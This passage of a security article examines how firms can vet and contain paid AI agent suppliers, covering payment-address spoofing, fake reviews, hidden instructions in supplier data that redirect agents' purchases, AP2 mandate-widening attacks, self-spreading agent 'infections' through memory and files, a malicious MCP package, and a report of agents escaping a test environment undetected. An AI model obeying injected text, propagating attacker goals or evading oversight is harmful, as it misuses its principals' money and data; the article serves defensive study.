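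Vetting the forecaster's owner doesn't help if the money goes to someone else. CoralOS, server software for running groups of agents, can hire an agent on another organisation's server and pay through an escrow on the Solana blockchain. Before creating the escrow, it requests a payment address from the remote server and uses whatever text comes back. Louck ran the payment code of version 1.4.0 against a rogue server, and the software accepted the attacker's address as the payee. No language model takes part in this step, so a better model wouldn't prevent the theft.

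Nothing checks that the address belongs to the supplier. Louck's proposed fix requires the other side to prove that it controls a published identity, then confirms that this identity may use the wallet. In tests, the fix blocked six bad requests, including ones with a revoked identity and an outdated key, and let the authorised wallet through. But if the software can't look up the identity, it only logs the problem and allows the payment.

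By default, CoralOS has no list of permitted payees, and Louck notes that one would add protection. The list would have to contain each payee's payment address. If the consultancy approved "the forecaster" by name and its software fetched the address at each payment, the CoralOS flaw would return. It would be safer for the consultancy to get the address once, confirm it through a separate channel such as a phone call to the owner, and treat any later change as a new application.

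A registry can send an agent to the wrong address. Fetch.ai's uAgents, a toolkit for building agents, looks up other agents' web addresses in a central registry and doesn't check for a signature on the answer. Louck pointed the toolkit at a false registry, and a message containing a mock payment credential went to the attacker's server. Signed answers would prevent this as long as nobody steals the registry's signing key.

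### A thousand dollars of trade for one dollar

Past sales are weak evidence if a supplier could have bought from itself under other identities. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur of Microsoft Research argued that unless a central authority ties each identity to one person, someone can almost always pose as many people. The exceptions depend on unrealistic assumptions, such as everyone having about the same computing resources.

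Suppose the forecaster's owner sends the same dollar from one of their wallets to another 1,000 times, at a fee of $0.001 per payment. The public record now shows $1,000 of trade, while the owner has spent $1 on fees and still has the original dollar. If returning the dollar each time takes a separate transfer, the fees rise to $2. A buying agent that required suppliers to have at least $1,000 in past sales would accept the forecaster.

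A supplier that can easily get a new identity can also abandon a bad record. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied markets in which anyone can drop a name and return under a new one. If newcomers were fully trusted, participants could profit by cheating and then starting again. Participants therefore have to treat every newcomer worse until it has built up a record, which penalizes honest newcomers as well as cheats. Friedman and Resnick considered charging for new names, which keeps some honest people out, and having a trusted body issue each person one name that can't be replaced. The second remedy needs the kind of central authority that open registries for agents are meant to avoid.

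Another response is to give more weight to raters who are themselves trusted. Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina proposed a method called EigenTrust in 2003, for networks where strangers swapped files. Let cᵢⱼ be the share of agent i's trust that goes to agent j, based on their past dealings, with each agent's shares adding up to 1. The list of scores t is the solution to

t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap.

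Here C is the table of shares, p divides a fixed amount of trust among a few agents chosen in advance, and a is the fraction of the total that comes from p. A ring of fake identities that rate only each other scores zero if no trusted agent has rated any of them, even if the ring has ten thousand members.

The ring does much better once it has won over a few honest agents. Suppose that honest agents give a share ε (epsilon) of their trust to the ring, none of whose members is in p, and that the ring sends nothing back. Its total score S is then

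S = (1 − a)ε / [a + (1 − a)ε].

With a = 0.1 and ε = 2%, S is about 15%. The ring gets more than seven times the share it received from honest agents because trust that enters the ring keeps circulating inside it. The ring can raise its total by deceiving more honest agents, but not by adding fake identities. The method also depends entirely on the choice of the first trusted agents, which is easy for a company running its own marketplace but contentious for a public registry.

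### How much of the feedback is fake

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* collected every identity and feedback record in ERC-8004's registries on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. It treats reviewers as probable Sybil identities if the first money in their wallets traces back to the same account.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
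| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as probable Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged records | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of moving a score past 90 out of 100 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

A shared funder suggests a common owner but doesn't prove it, since a service that sets up wallets could fund many unrelated people. The case for a common owner is stronger because of how the reviewers behaved. The largest groups reviewed long series of agents, giving each the same scores and labels, and one reviewer on Base rated a single agent 1,181 times. Among agents that also had unflagged reviews, the flagged reviews raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by about 9 on BNB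 Smart Chain.

Few of the reviewers seem to have bought anything. At least 98.7% of the records on each blockchain included neither proof of payment nor a reference to a task. Only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever sent the type of USDC transfer that x402 uses. A separate analysis, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, found that the network of ratings is sparse and that agents rarely rate one another.

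The low cost of moving a score comes partly from the arithmetic. The registry's summary function returns a plain average. An agent with n ratings that average m reaches a target τ (tau) after one more rating of

v = (n + 1)τ − nm.

If the forecaster has ten ratings averaging 80, a single rating of 190 raises the average to 90. If ratings were capped at 100, the owner would need ten perfect scores to get the same result, which would cost less than three cents in total on Base. Using the median instead of the average would stop one extreme score from deciding the result. But an attacker could still control the median by posting about as many ratings as the honest reviewers had, and rated agents on Base have an average of only 4.3 ratings each.

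*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends tying each review to a real payment or task, and suggests giving more weight to reviewers who have paid more. This would remove most of the current feedback, but owners who pay themselves still get real receipts. At Base's prices, the owner who spent $1 to create $1,000 of trade could attach the receipts to 1,000 perfect reviews for another $2.70. The paper also recommends capping the influence of all reviewers with the same funder, which would raise the cost more because the owner would then need sources of money that looked unrelated.

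The consultancy could instead count only reviews from organisations it already knows. The registry supports this, since its summary function requires a list of the reviewers to count. A small firm may not recognise any of the reviewers, in which case the public score shouldn't affect its decision.

### Letting the buying agent choose

The consultancy could skip vetting and let the research agent compare suppliers itself. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested this in a simulated market where 100 customer agents ordered meals and home repairs from 300 business agents. Some businesses cheated by inventing awards and certificates, posting fake reviews, warning of food poisoning at rival restaurants, or injecting instructions into their messages.

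Anthropic's Claude Sonnet resisted every attack, and only the most aggressive injections worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Injection made GPT-4o and two small open models send every payment to the cheating business. Fake credentials and reviews were enough to make the two small models pay cheats more.

Honest businesses could also lose for reasons unrelated to quality. Five of the six models in one comparison accepted the first offer they received between 80% and 100% of the time, so a business gained more by answering quickly than by making a better offer. Agents also made worse choices when they had more search results. As the limit on results rose from 3 to 100, the value that customers got from their purchases fell from about 1,800 to 600 with Claude Sonnet 4, and from 1,850 to 1,700 with GPT-4.1. A short list of approved suppliers may therefore improve an agent's choices as well as security.

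An agent that resists familiar tricks may still fall for strange ones. *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026) used 2,500 Wikipedia articles, on subjects from Soviet history to neural networks, to generate about 30,000 odd bargaining tactics and tested them in a market with one buyer and one seller. The seller had ten coffee beans and valued each at $4, so it lost money below that price. The buyer valued them at $8 each and had $30 to spend. Without the tactics, all 1,000 negotiations ended at prices that suited both sides. With them, a seller running on GPT-5.1 sometimes sold at a loss. One buyer cited a fictitious "Geneva Coffee Convention" that limited the price to $2, and another claimed that its payment algorithm couldn't go any higher.

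The experiment shows that a model that bargains sensibly in ordinary conditions can accept an absurd claim as a reason to lose money. The victim here was a seller, so the experiment doesn't measure how well a buying agent vets suppliers, but a supplier could make absurd claims too. Huang and colleagues say that forthcoming work found a similar pattern in several newer models, including GPT-5.4, but they don't give a rate. A person or a fixed rule should therefore make the final decision about who joins the list.

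### Whether to trust a supplier's suppliers

The forecaster may buy its weather data from another agent, which may rent computing time from a third. Neither of those two agents is on the consultancy's list, and the wallet can't check them because the consultancy never pays them, but their errors can still reach the consultancy through the forecasts. Louck calls this transitive trust, where a buying agent trusts whatever its services and registries send without checking the content cryptographically. Huang and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a single malicious message passed through more than 100 agents, some running on models as capable as GPT-5.

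Approving the forecaster for its forecasts is different from trusting its judgement of other suppliers. An Ethereum standard records the second kind of trust link by link for named agents, using trust levels borrowed from OpenPGP, a system for encrypted email. OpenPGP accepts a key once enough partly trusted people have signed it. The Ethereum standard instead requires every link on a path to meet a minimum level, so that many weak endorsements can't add up to a strong one. But the minimum doesn't account for the path's length. If each link independently has a 5% chance of being a mistake, a path of five links has a 23% chance of containing at least one mistake.

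*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) treats trust as an amount of money instead of a level. Each agent limits how much money it will trust another agent with, and a payment goes through only if the limits along one or more paths from the buyer to the supplier can cover it. The payment uses up part of the limit on every link in those paths until the buyer leaves feedback. A good or neutral review restores that part, while a bad one removes it permanently.

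The benefit is a ceiling on losses. Suppose honest agents have only two links to an attacker's group of identities, with a limit of $10 on each. Every path into the group has to cross one of those links, so

money at risk ≤ $10 + $10 = $20.

The total stays at $20 whether the attacker creates four identities or ten thousand, even with limits of $1,000 between them. In simulations based on Ethereum transactions from January to August 2026, losses stayed within the ceiling against up to 10,000 fake identities. To raise the ceiling, the attacker has to persuade honest agents to extend more trust, for example by doing good work for a while.

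A malicious buyer could try to use up honest suppliers' limits by leaving bad reviews. Zhang, Luo and Kate make this expensive by giving a new buyer room in the network only after it has paid honest suppliers and reviewed them well. They also restrict the length of paths. With at most four links in a path, each dollar an attacker pays to honest suppliers can destroy at most $3 of the room between honest agents. Approving a common type of payment costs 4 to 21 cents, which is reasonable for a $15 translation but more than the price of a one-cent freight query. Like EigenTrust, the system also needs some honest agents to start from.

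The ceiling covers only payments. If the forecaster buys false weather data for a cent and the consultancy relies on it to tell a client to reroute a ship, the loss could be thousands of dollars. The consultancy shouldn't treat its approval of the forecaster as approval of the weather supplier. It can require the forecaster to name the suppliers it relies on, announce changes, and accept responsibility for what they provide. If the research agent wants to buy from the weather supplier directly, the consultancy should vet that supplier as it would any new one.

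## When an approved supplier is taken over

In the earlier example, an outsider seizes the data supplier on Tuesday and goes unnoticed until Friday. For those three days, the consultancy's approval of the supplier helps the outsider.

Payments to the supplier already pass the wallet's check. The research agent queries the supplier all day and expects to read its replies, so an attacker needs no pretext to send the agent a message. People also watch approved suppliers less closely than strangers. An alert for new payees won't go off, and a one-cent payment to a familiar address looks like all the others.

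The outsider collects every payment if they have the supplier's payment key. If they control only the server, they can change what it sends, but the wallet rejects any new payment address, so payments still reach the real owner. Without the key, they therefore gain little from extra orders and more from what the supplier's messages can make the research agent do.

### The confused deputy

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into misusing its own authority. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare in about 1977. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could save usage statistics there, and Tymshare kept its billing records in the same directory. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one customer named the billing file. The customer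 had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the customer's request, and could not specify which one it was using. Extra checks didn't solve this. The compiler couldn't refuse every request for a file in its directory, because some might be legitimate, and the rule for opening a file had already grown to fourteen logical operators. Tymshare then let programs choose between two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

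Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a resource and grants permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would use its own capability for the statistics file. A customer without a capability for the billing file couldn't make the compiler write to it.

When hidden text in a freight record leads the research agent to order unwanted computing time, the agent is in much the same position as the compiler. The data supplier has no right to spend the consultancy's money, but the agent does, so the wallet signs the payment. The approved-recipient list covers what the agent may do but not whose request it is carrying out. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) makes the same comparison and recommends capabilities for AI agents.

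Capabilities are less reliable when a language model holds them than when a compiler does. In Hardy's compiler, ordinary code determined which authority to use at each step. A model that holds a capability for computing time while it reads freight records might still use that capability because of something in the records. It is safest for the agent not to hold the capability while it reads them.

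### What an outsider can do with the data supplier

The simplest way to exploit a seized supplier is to charge its customers more. The consultancy's mandate limits spending to $300 a month but doesn't limit the price of a query, so the outsider can raise the price from one cent to $1, or split each record into ten parts and charge for each. Either way the outsider can take the full $300, and another $300 if the takeover lasts into the next month.

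False data can cost more, and a spending cap doesn't limit the damage. Someone who has bet on freight rates could alter a few figures, leave the rest correct and charge the usual cent. The payments would look normal, so the consultancy would notice only by checking the data.

Hidden instructions can trigger unwanted orders. They could also lead the research agent to recommend one shipping line over another, or to include a client's confidential plans in its next query.

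The trouble can then spread inside the consultancy. The research agent writes its findings in a memo, and the agents that draft client letters and keep the accounts read it. Neither has dealt with the data supplier, and the memo comes from inside the firm, so they may give it even less scrutiny than the original record got.

### Attacks that leave AP2's signatures intact

AP2 is a good test of hidden instructions because it provides unusually strong proof that a principal approved a purchase. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) used it to build a shopping system with four agents, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In each trial of the first attack, a user wanted new basketball shoes for outdoor use. With honest listings, the ranking fitted the request in ten trials. When the researchers hid an instruction in one product's description, that product ranked first in all ten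 trials. In six of them, the ranking clearly contradicted the user's wishes, such as a preferred brand.

In the second attack, a malicious user tried to get another customer's stored details. The system exposed them in two of ten trials and made a partial attempt to retrieve them in three more.

Ten trials give only a rough estimate. At 95% confidence, ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 69%, and two out of ten with a true rate of about 3% to 56%. No signature failed in either attack, and the user still had to approve the cart, so the first attack worked by giving a person a bad recommendation.

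The protocol's second version lets an agent shop after the user has left, so the user no longer gets that last look at the cart. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, catalogued 48 threats to this version. They rated eight as high-risk in at least one type of deployment, by averaging a conventional severity score with one for features such as autonomy and tool use. The rating is a poor guide to how likely an attack is. No complete public deployment existed, so the team built its own and demonstrated five attacks that together cover the eight threats.

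| Attack shown by Aviv and colleagues | Attacker | Result | Proposed fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widened mandate | A merchant | The agent may spend $80 with any payee, although the user set a limit of $50 | Ordinary code compares the mandate with the user's limits |
| Look-alike tool | A merchant that runs a server on a shared tool layer | The merchant can use operations reserved for the credentials provider | Tie each tool name to one server and sign every call |
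| Mixed-up merchants | A merchant on a shared payments platform | The platform releases a payment token belonging to a rival's customer | Record which merchant each token belongs to, and check it |
| Forced downgrade | Someone who can interfere when the agent looks for merchants | The session falls back to AP2's weaker first version | Require an exact protocol address and refuse the fallback |
| Forged risk data | A buyer with a stolen card | The verifiers skip an extra identity check | Accept only signed risk data from an authorised source |

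An outsider who took over a merchant could use the first attack directly. Suppose a user asks for one camera costing no more than $50. One part of the shopping agent, the checker, compares the proposed mandate with the request, but an earlier change to its prompt lets it accept deviations that seem justified. The merchant claims in its terms that the purchase may need a spending limit of up to $80 and that the payee will be known at checkout. Its price tool returns a range of $50 to $80 with no payee. The checker raises no objection, the user approves the mandate, and the merchant later charges $80 for the same camera.

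The consultancy's own list would still block a new payee, but not an approved merchant that takes the extra $30.

Aviv and colleagues demonstrated the attacks on their own system but don't report success rates, so their results don't establish how often the attacks would work elsewhere. Their scanner for these weaknesses found all six threats in a test deployment where buyer and merchant shared a tool server, but only three of five in one where each side used several agents. One of the two it missed was the misleading context that the camera attack relies on.

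### Instructions that spread between agents

A hidden instruction can also tell an agent to pass it on to other agents. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes two demonstrations from 2024. In one, a compromised agent copied a malicious prompt to the agents connected to it. In the other, an attack spread among agents through images.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave six agents a shared coding project. One agent's prompt promoted an idea and told that agent to recruit the others. The researchers developed such prompts by having a model repeatedly rewrite the ones that spread best. They counted an agent as infected only if its memory file clearly advocated the idea at the end.

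Harmless ideas, such as concern for whales, spread more easily than harmful ones. A call for AI systems to dominate humans spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. A short warning in the agents' instructions stopped nearly all the spread. Ideas also spread poorly when the first agent could reach the rest only through one intermediary, as the data supplier does with the consultancy's other agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited".

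*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) gives more reason for concern, because its agents never talked to each other and were connected only by the files their users exchanged. It simulated 36 workplaces and households of 3 to 12 people, each of whom had an assistant with a private memory. One file in each simulation carried an attack that led an assistant to remember a goal chosen by the attacker and to send later documents through the attacker's server, which added a clean copy of the attack to each document.

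The goal reached 38% of assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna, 47% on Kimi K2.6, 85% on GPT-OSS-120B and 98% on DeepSeek V4 Pro. It passed through at least four assistants in a row in 24% of the runs with Luna and 76% of those with DeepSeek. The goal spread less with Luna mainly because infected Luna assistants put the attack into fewer new files. When a clean Luna assistant read an infected file, it still adopted the goal 69% of the time.

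Larger simulations with 30 assistants show that infected files make an outbreak hard to end. In one run, a single file kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps and led, directly or through later copies, to 22 of the 30 infections. If the consultancy cleared its agents' memories but left an infected memo in a shared folder, the next agent to read the memo could restart the outbreak.

These attacks took a lot of work. The researchers tuned a separate attack for each model and ran 4,002 development jobs before they had one that spread on Luna. They gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost. By then, the attack was reaching a second assistant in about a fifth of runs. Nothing screened what the assistants stored in memory, and they could contact any public server. An ordinary classifier later flagged every infected memory from the main attack, along with 4 of 24 harmless ones.

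*Share-Borne AI Virus* recommends a list of servers that agents may contact, which would cut off an unknown attacker's copying service. A seized supplier weakens that defence because the research agent has to contact the data supplier to buy anything. The supplier's server would therefore be on the list, and the outsider could run the copying service there. The experiments didn't test this case. The consultancy would probably have to restrict what the agent sends as well as where it sends it, for instance by letting it send this supplier short queries but no documents.

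### When an update is the attack

An outsider may not need to attack the supplier if the supplier installs software that the outsider controls. Many agents connect to tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In September 2025 the security company Koi reported that an MCP package called postmark-mcp, which let agents send email through the Postmark service, was copying every message to its developer's server.

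The developer had copied Postmark's official code and published it under the same name on npm, a public library of software packages. Koi says fifteen versions worked properly before version 1.0.16 added one line with a hidden recipient. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), the developer first uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on the 17th. Koi describes the package as one that users had come to rely on, but if these dates are right, it had worked properly for only two days. Koi published its findings on the 25th, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*, by which time the malicious version had been available for eight days.

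Koi guesses that 300 organisations used the package and that 3,000 to 15,000 emails leaked each day. These figures are very uncertain because Koi assumed that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. The developer deleted the package after Koi contacted him, but copies already on users' machines kept working and leaking emails.

If the developer acted for himself, as Koi believes, he was a dishonest supplier of software. An honest business that installed his package would still have been compromised. If the consultancy's translator had used the package to return finished documents, the developer would have received a copy of each one, and the translator's owner might not have known.

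A larger attack that month did start with a takeover. A single phishing email gave an outsider control of more than 18 npm packages, according to Expert Insights' *AI-Assistant MCP Downloaded 1,500 Times Per Week Found Stealing Emails*. Suppliers with different owners and separate keys can depend on the same package, so one such takeover could compromise several suppliers at once.

### The cost of three days

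The consultancy's $300 cap keeps its direct losses small, so a larger buyer makes a better example. A freight broker's agent normally pays its data supplier $50 three times a day. After a takeover, the supplier induces 20 such payments a day. Let n be the number of payments a day, v the value of each, C the daily cap for this supplier, d the days until someone notices and r the further days until payments stop. The loss is then

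L = min(nv, C) × (d + r).

If there is no cap and payments stop as soon as someone notices on the third day, the broker loses 20 × $50 × 3 = $3,000. A daily cap of $200 cuts this to $600 and leaves room for the usual $150 of purchases. If the wallet resets the cap at midnight, though, a takeover from noon on Tuesday to noon on Friday spans four calendar days, and the thief can collect $800.

A takeover may last longer than three days. If it lasted as long as the malicious postmark-mcp version was available before Koi's report, it would cost $8,000 without the cap and $1,600 with it. *Share-Borne AI Virus* recounts that in 2026, OpenAI agents that had escaped a test environment operated for days inside the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, before anyone detected them.

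The chance of a takeover grows with the list. If each of 20 suppliers has an independent 2% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance of at least one compromise is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%.

For the consultancy's three suppliers, the chance that at least one is taken over in a year is about 6%. This assumes a yearly risk of 2% per supplier, and the result is sensitive to that assumption. With 20 suppliers, a yearly risk of 1% gives 18%, and a risk of 5% gives 64%. At 2%, the broker should expect an average of 0.4 takeovers a year. If all 20 suppliers are like the first, the average loss is $1,200 a year without the caps and $240 with them.

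Suppliers that share software do not fail independently. Suppose all 20 suppliers rely on one package, and the only risk is a 2% chance that an outsider seizes it. The average yearly loss is the same, but it now comes as a rare loss of $60,000, or $12,000 if each supplier has a $200 daily cap. A single cap of $1,000 a day across all suppliers would limit the loss to $3,000. The broker needs both types of cap, because with only the total cap, a thief who controls one supplier could take $1,000 a day.

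All these figures leave out the cost of false data and leaked documents, which could be much larger.

### Limiting what a seized supplier can do

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions it needs for its current task. The daily cap and a price limit are both examples. If the consultancy's wallet were limited to two cents a query, an outsider would need 15,000 queries to take the full $300. Zhang and colleagues describe wallets that can also enforce rate limits, which would stop a sudden rush of small payments. The agent could also lose its permission to order computing time whenever it reads freight records, as in Hardy's remedy.

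The consultancy could go further and split the research agent in two. One agent would read the suppliers' material but have no access to the wallet. It would pass on only fixed fields, such as a port, a date and a price, and ordinary code would reject anything else. The other agent would place the orders without seeing the suppliers' text. Debi and colleagues recommend separating a model's reasoning from security-critical decisions, though they didn't test it. Part of Aviv and colleagues' fix for the camera attack similarly forces tool results into a strict format.

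A field that accepts only a number can't carry a hidden instruction, but it can carry a false price. The split therefore protects the consultancy's other permissions but doesn't prevent bad data or reduce the broker's $600 loss if the thief raises prices. Translations are harder to handle because they don't fit into fixed fields, so the paying agent would have to work without reading them.

When text has to move between agents, the software can track where it came from. Aviv and colleagues propose labeling a merchant's terms with their origin, so that an agent can learn of a fee from them but can't use them to justify a higher spending limit. This applies the older idea of information-flow integrity, which restricts what untrusted data may influence. Rajani, Garg and Rezk worked out the formal relationship between that idea and Hardy's problem in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence,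 and confused deputy attacks*. Language models make the labels hard to maintain, because anything a model writes after reading a freight record might reflect that record. If the software labels all of it as untrusted, the agent may soon be unable to act on its own notes.

Even so, on Friday the labels would let the consultancy find and withdraw every memo that had used freight data since Tuesday. Without them, it would have to search by hand or discard three days of work.

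Version pinning means approving one exact copy of a program and refusing updates until someone has checked them. A user who had pinned the last clean version of postmark-mcp would have avoided the leak. The approval has to be for the program's contents, because a name or location can stay the same while the contents change. Datadog Security Labs' *npm supply chain attacks, Amazon Bedrock security, and MCP vulnerabilities* describes a flaw in the code editor Cursor that let an attacker add a malicious command to a harmless file after the user had approved it, without triggering a new request for approval.

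Pinning also delays security fixes, and the consultancy can pin only software that it runs itself. The data supplier's program runs on the supplier's server, where an intruder can change it without sending anyone an update.

Expiring approvals put a limit on takeovers that nobody notices. If a takeover is equally likely at any point in an approval period of T days, and the thief can't pass the renewal, the average exposure for d ≤ T is

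d − d²/(2T) days.

If a takeover is detected after three days and the $200 cap applies, weekly renewal lowers the broker's average loss from $600 to $471, and monthly renewal lowers it only to $570. Renewal helps more if nobody would otherwise notice the takeover. A monthly approval would then end after 15 days on average, costing the broker $3,000, and a weekly one after 3.5 days, costing $700. But a renewal that only requires the supplier to sign with its existing key won't stop someone who has stolen the key. To stop them, the broker would have to contact the owner through a separate channel, and few firms will do that every week for 20 suppliers.

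Revoking approval quickly can save more money with less effort. If someone notices the fraud on Friday evening, but the only person who can edit the list is away until Monday morning, the fraud continues for about two and a half more days and takes about another $500. The broker could let any employee or an automatic alarm suspend a supplier, but require a senior person to approve one. A false alarm would interrupt the data feed for a few hours, and someone might trigger alarms deliberately to hurt a rival, but neither is likely to cost as much as an extra weekend of theft.

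The supplier's owner or another customer may discover the takeover before the consultancy does. Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between agents can produce failures that "no single organisation's controls can reach", and this is a fairly simple example. The consultancy can suspend a supplier in seconds, but only after someone tells it about the takeover. It could require prompt warning as a condition of approval, with a phone number that doesn't depend on the supplier's own systems.

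After suspending the data supplier, the consultancy should stop its agents from contacting the supplier's server and remove the suspect records and memos from shared folders. It should clear the agents' memories only after that, since an agent that restarts while an infected memo is still available may read it again. When the owner regains control of the supplier, the supplier will need a new payment key, because the thief may have kept a copy of the old one. The consultancy should then treat the supplier as a new applicant.

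## Checking that data, compute and services were delivered

A supplier can fail to deliver even if nobody has taken it over. When the research agent buys a freight record, the one-cent payment goes through on a blockchain and the record comes back over the web. Either can succeed without the other. Even if the record arrives, its figures may be wrong. The computing supplier may have used a slower machine than it advertised, and the translator may have left out a paragraph.

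### When payment and delivery come apart

In *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, Li, Wang and Wang (2026) start from the condition that the number of deliveries should equal the number of payments for each buyer and item. They were able to cause both more deliveries than payments and more payments than deliveries, using a local copy of the system, a test version of the Base blockchain and several public test services.

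A buyer can pay and receive nothing if someone copies its signed payment on the way to the supplier and submits it first. Any software that handles the request, such as a logging tool, can read the signature, and USDC lets anyone submit it. In the test, the copy reached the blockchain first and the buyer paid. Each authorisation works only once, so the supplier's own attempt to collect failed, and its server refused the request as unpaid. The signature fixes the recipient, so the attacker gains nothing and the supplier is paid for a record it never sent. An honest supplier could find the payment in its own account and correct the error.

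Three other attacks hurt the seller. In one test, a service answered 248 of 1,000 simultaneous copies of a request for a single payment of a tenth of a cent. In another, nginx, a common web server program, had stored a paid page and gave it to all 1,000 visitors who hadn't paid. If a seller sends the goods before the payment is final on the blockchain, the payment may also be reversed. Li and colleagues put the chance of this at up to 5.18%, but that figure mostly reflects their assumption of a 5% chance of reversal, and they saw no reversals on the test network. The fifth attack comes before any payment. A single listing with a carefully written description won about 70% of the choices that three language models made between sellers.

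To counter the payment attacks, Li and colleagues propose that the buyer sign the names of the item and the facilitator along with the amount, and that only that facilitator be able to submit the payment. The seller would record each payment as used before releasing anything, and would mark paid pages so that other software doesn't store them. The seller would also wait longer for larger payments. On Base, they suggest waiting for at least 3 blocks for payments below $1 and 12 for those above $10. These waits took about 6 and 25 seconds in their tests, and the longer one would be no trouble for a $15 translation.

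Facilitators have similar gaps. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 facilitators against eight security rules and found 49 violations, with at least one at every facilitator. Together, the 15 handled 99% of the x402 payments observed in the study. Much of the trouble arises because the seller does the work after the facilitator has checked the payment but before the facilitator submits it. Meanwhile, the buyer can empty its wallet, let the payment expire or use the same payment elsewhere.

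Wang and colleagues obtained service from their own test shop without paying through two facilitators. One reported success although the wallet couldn't cover the payment, and the other accepted a payment that had already gone through. They rate another ten facilitators as high-risk but didn't confirm the flaw, because that would have meant cheating real shops. An early version of Coinbase's toolkit for Flask, a web framework, made cheating easier by releasing the goods as soon as a payment passed the initial check. One of the largest facilitators also ran instructions from the buyer's signature data without checking them, so a buyer could have made it give away its own funds.

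On Base, about 2% of the x402 payments that facilitators submitted in late 2025 failed, most often because someone had already used or cancelled the authorisation. 57 senders accounted for more than a million of those repeat attempts. They may have been trying to get free service or running badly written retry software. The blockchain doesn't show whether they received anything.

Wang and colleagues recommend that a facilitator reserve each payment when it passes the check and repeat the check just before submission. Sellers should either release goods only after the payment succeeds or be able to undo the work. By February 2026, Coinbase and two other companies had confirmed six of the flaws and fixed some of them.

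Jiang and colleagues found a failure in each direction in their formal models and reproduced both in software. In one form of x402, a buyer pays with signed vouchers that the seller cashes later in a batch. In a test, the buyer received the service and then withdrew its balance, which left the seller with a worthless voucher. Coinbase's code allowed this, while two other implementations blocked it. Setting the money aside before delivery fixes the problem.

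In the other case, a server using MPP accepted a payment over Lightning, a payment network for bitcoin, and then failed to deliver. A buyer that restarted the purchase paid twice. Jiang and colleagues propose that the server record the delivery it owes as soon as it accepts the payment, so that the buyer can ask again with the same proof of payment. This has to work alongside the defence against repeated requests, because an honest buyer with a broken connection and a cheat looking for free copies both send the same proof twice. The server can satisfy the honest buyer without doing new work for the cheat by saving the finished result and returning it whenever the proof is sent again.

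These repairs help an honest supplier deliver exactly once, but a dishonest supplier could adopt all of them and still send an empty file. Li and colleagues leave malicious sellers out of their analysis, and Wang and colleagues leave out malicious facilitators.

### Releasing the payment and the goods together

An exchange is atomic if both sides get what they agreed to or neither does. *A402* (2026) proposes a way to achieve this with trusted hardware, a sealed part of the supplier's processor that can prove which program it ran. The hardware does the job, encrypts the result and picks a secret number t. It then publishes

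T = t · G,

where G is a fixed public point on an elliptic curve. Anyone can use T to check a claim about t, but nobody can feasibly work out t from T. The buyer receives the encrypted result and commits to a payment that the supplier can collect only by revealing t, which also unlocks the result. If the supplier never reveals t, it doesn't get paid.

The supplier needs suitable hardware, and the buyer has to trust the company that made it. Like the cryptographic proofs in Lin and colleagues' design, the hardware verifies only the program, not the freight records the program reads.

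Those proofs don't depend on sealed hardware, but for a large language model, producing the proof usually takes far more computing than producing the answer. Proving the answer to a one-cent query would therefore cost much more than the query itself. A proof makes more sense for a short calculation when a lot of money depends on the result.

Paying in small instalments, as in an MPP session, is cheaper, but it only limits the loss. If the agent pays for computing by the minute at $2 an hour, it risks about three cents at a time, and it can save its progress and move to another supplier. Instalments protect the agent less when it needs the complete result, since half a translated customs notice may be worth nothing. They also need careful accounting. In Jiang and colleagues' model of an MPP session, a server counted a charge, its reply got lost, and it counted the charge again when the buyer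 retried. The server can avoid this by recording the request, the charge and the result together, so that a retry returns the earlier result.

### Comparing data from several suppliers

The simplest way to check a freight figure is to buy it from another supplier too. Suppose three suppliers put the cost of shipping a container from Shanghai to Rotterdam at $2,000, $2,010 and $2,600. The research agent can use the median, $2,010, and query the $2,600 figure. Buying everything three times would cut the number of questions the consultancy can afford each month from 30,000 to 10,000, which may well be enough.

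With 2m + 1 sources, the median stays within the range of the honest figures as long as no more than m sources report false figures. If m + 1 sources collude, they can set the median to any number. For example, if two of the three suppliers agree to report $2,600, the median is $2,600 and the honest supplier appears to be wrong. An agent that drops suppliers for disagreeing with the majority would then drop the honest one.

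Adding suppliers helps only if they make their mistakes independently. If each of three suppliers has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%.

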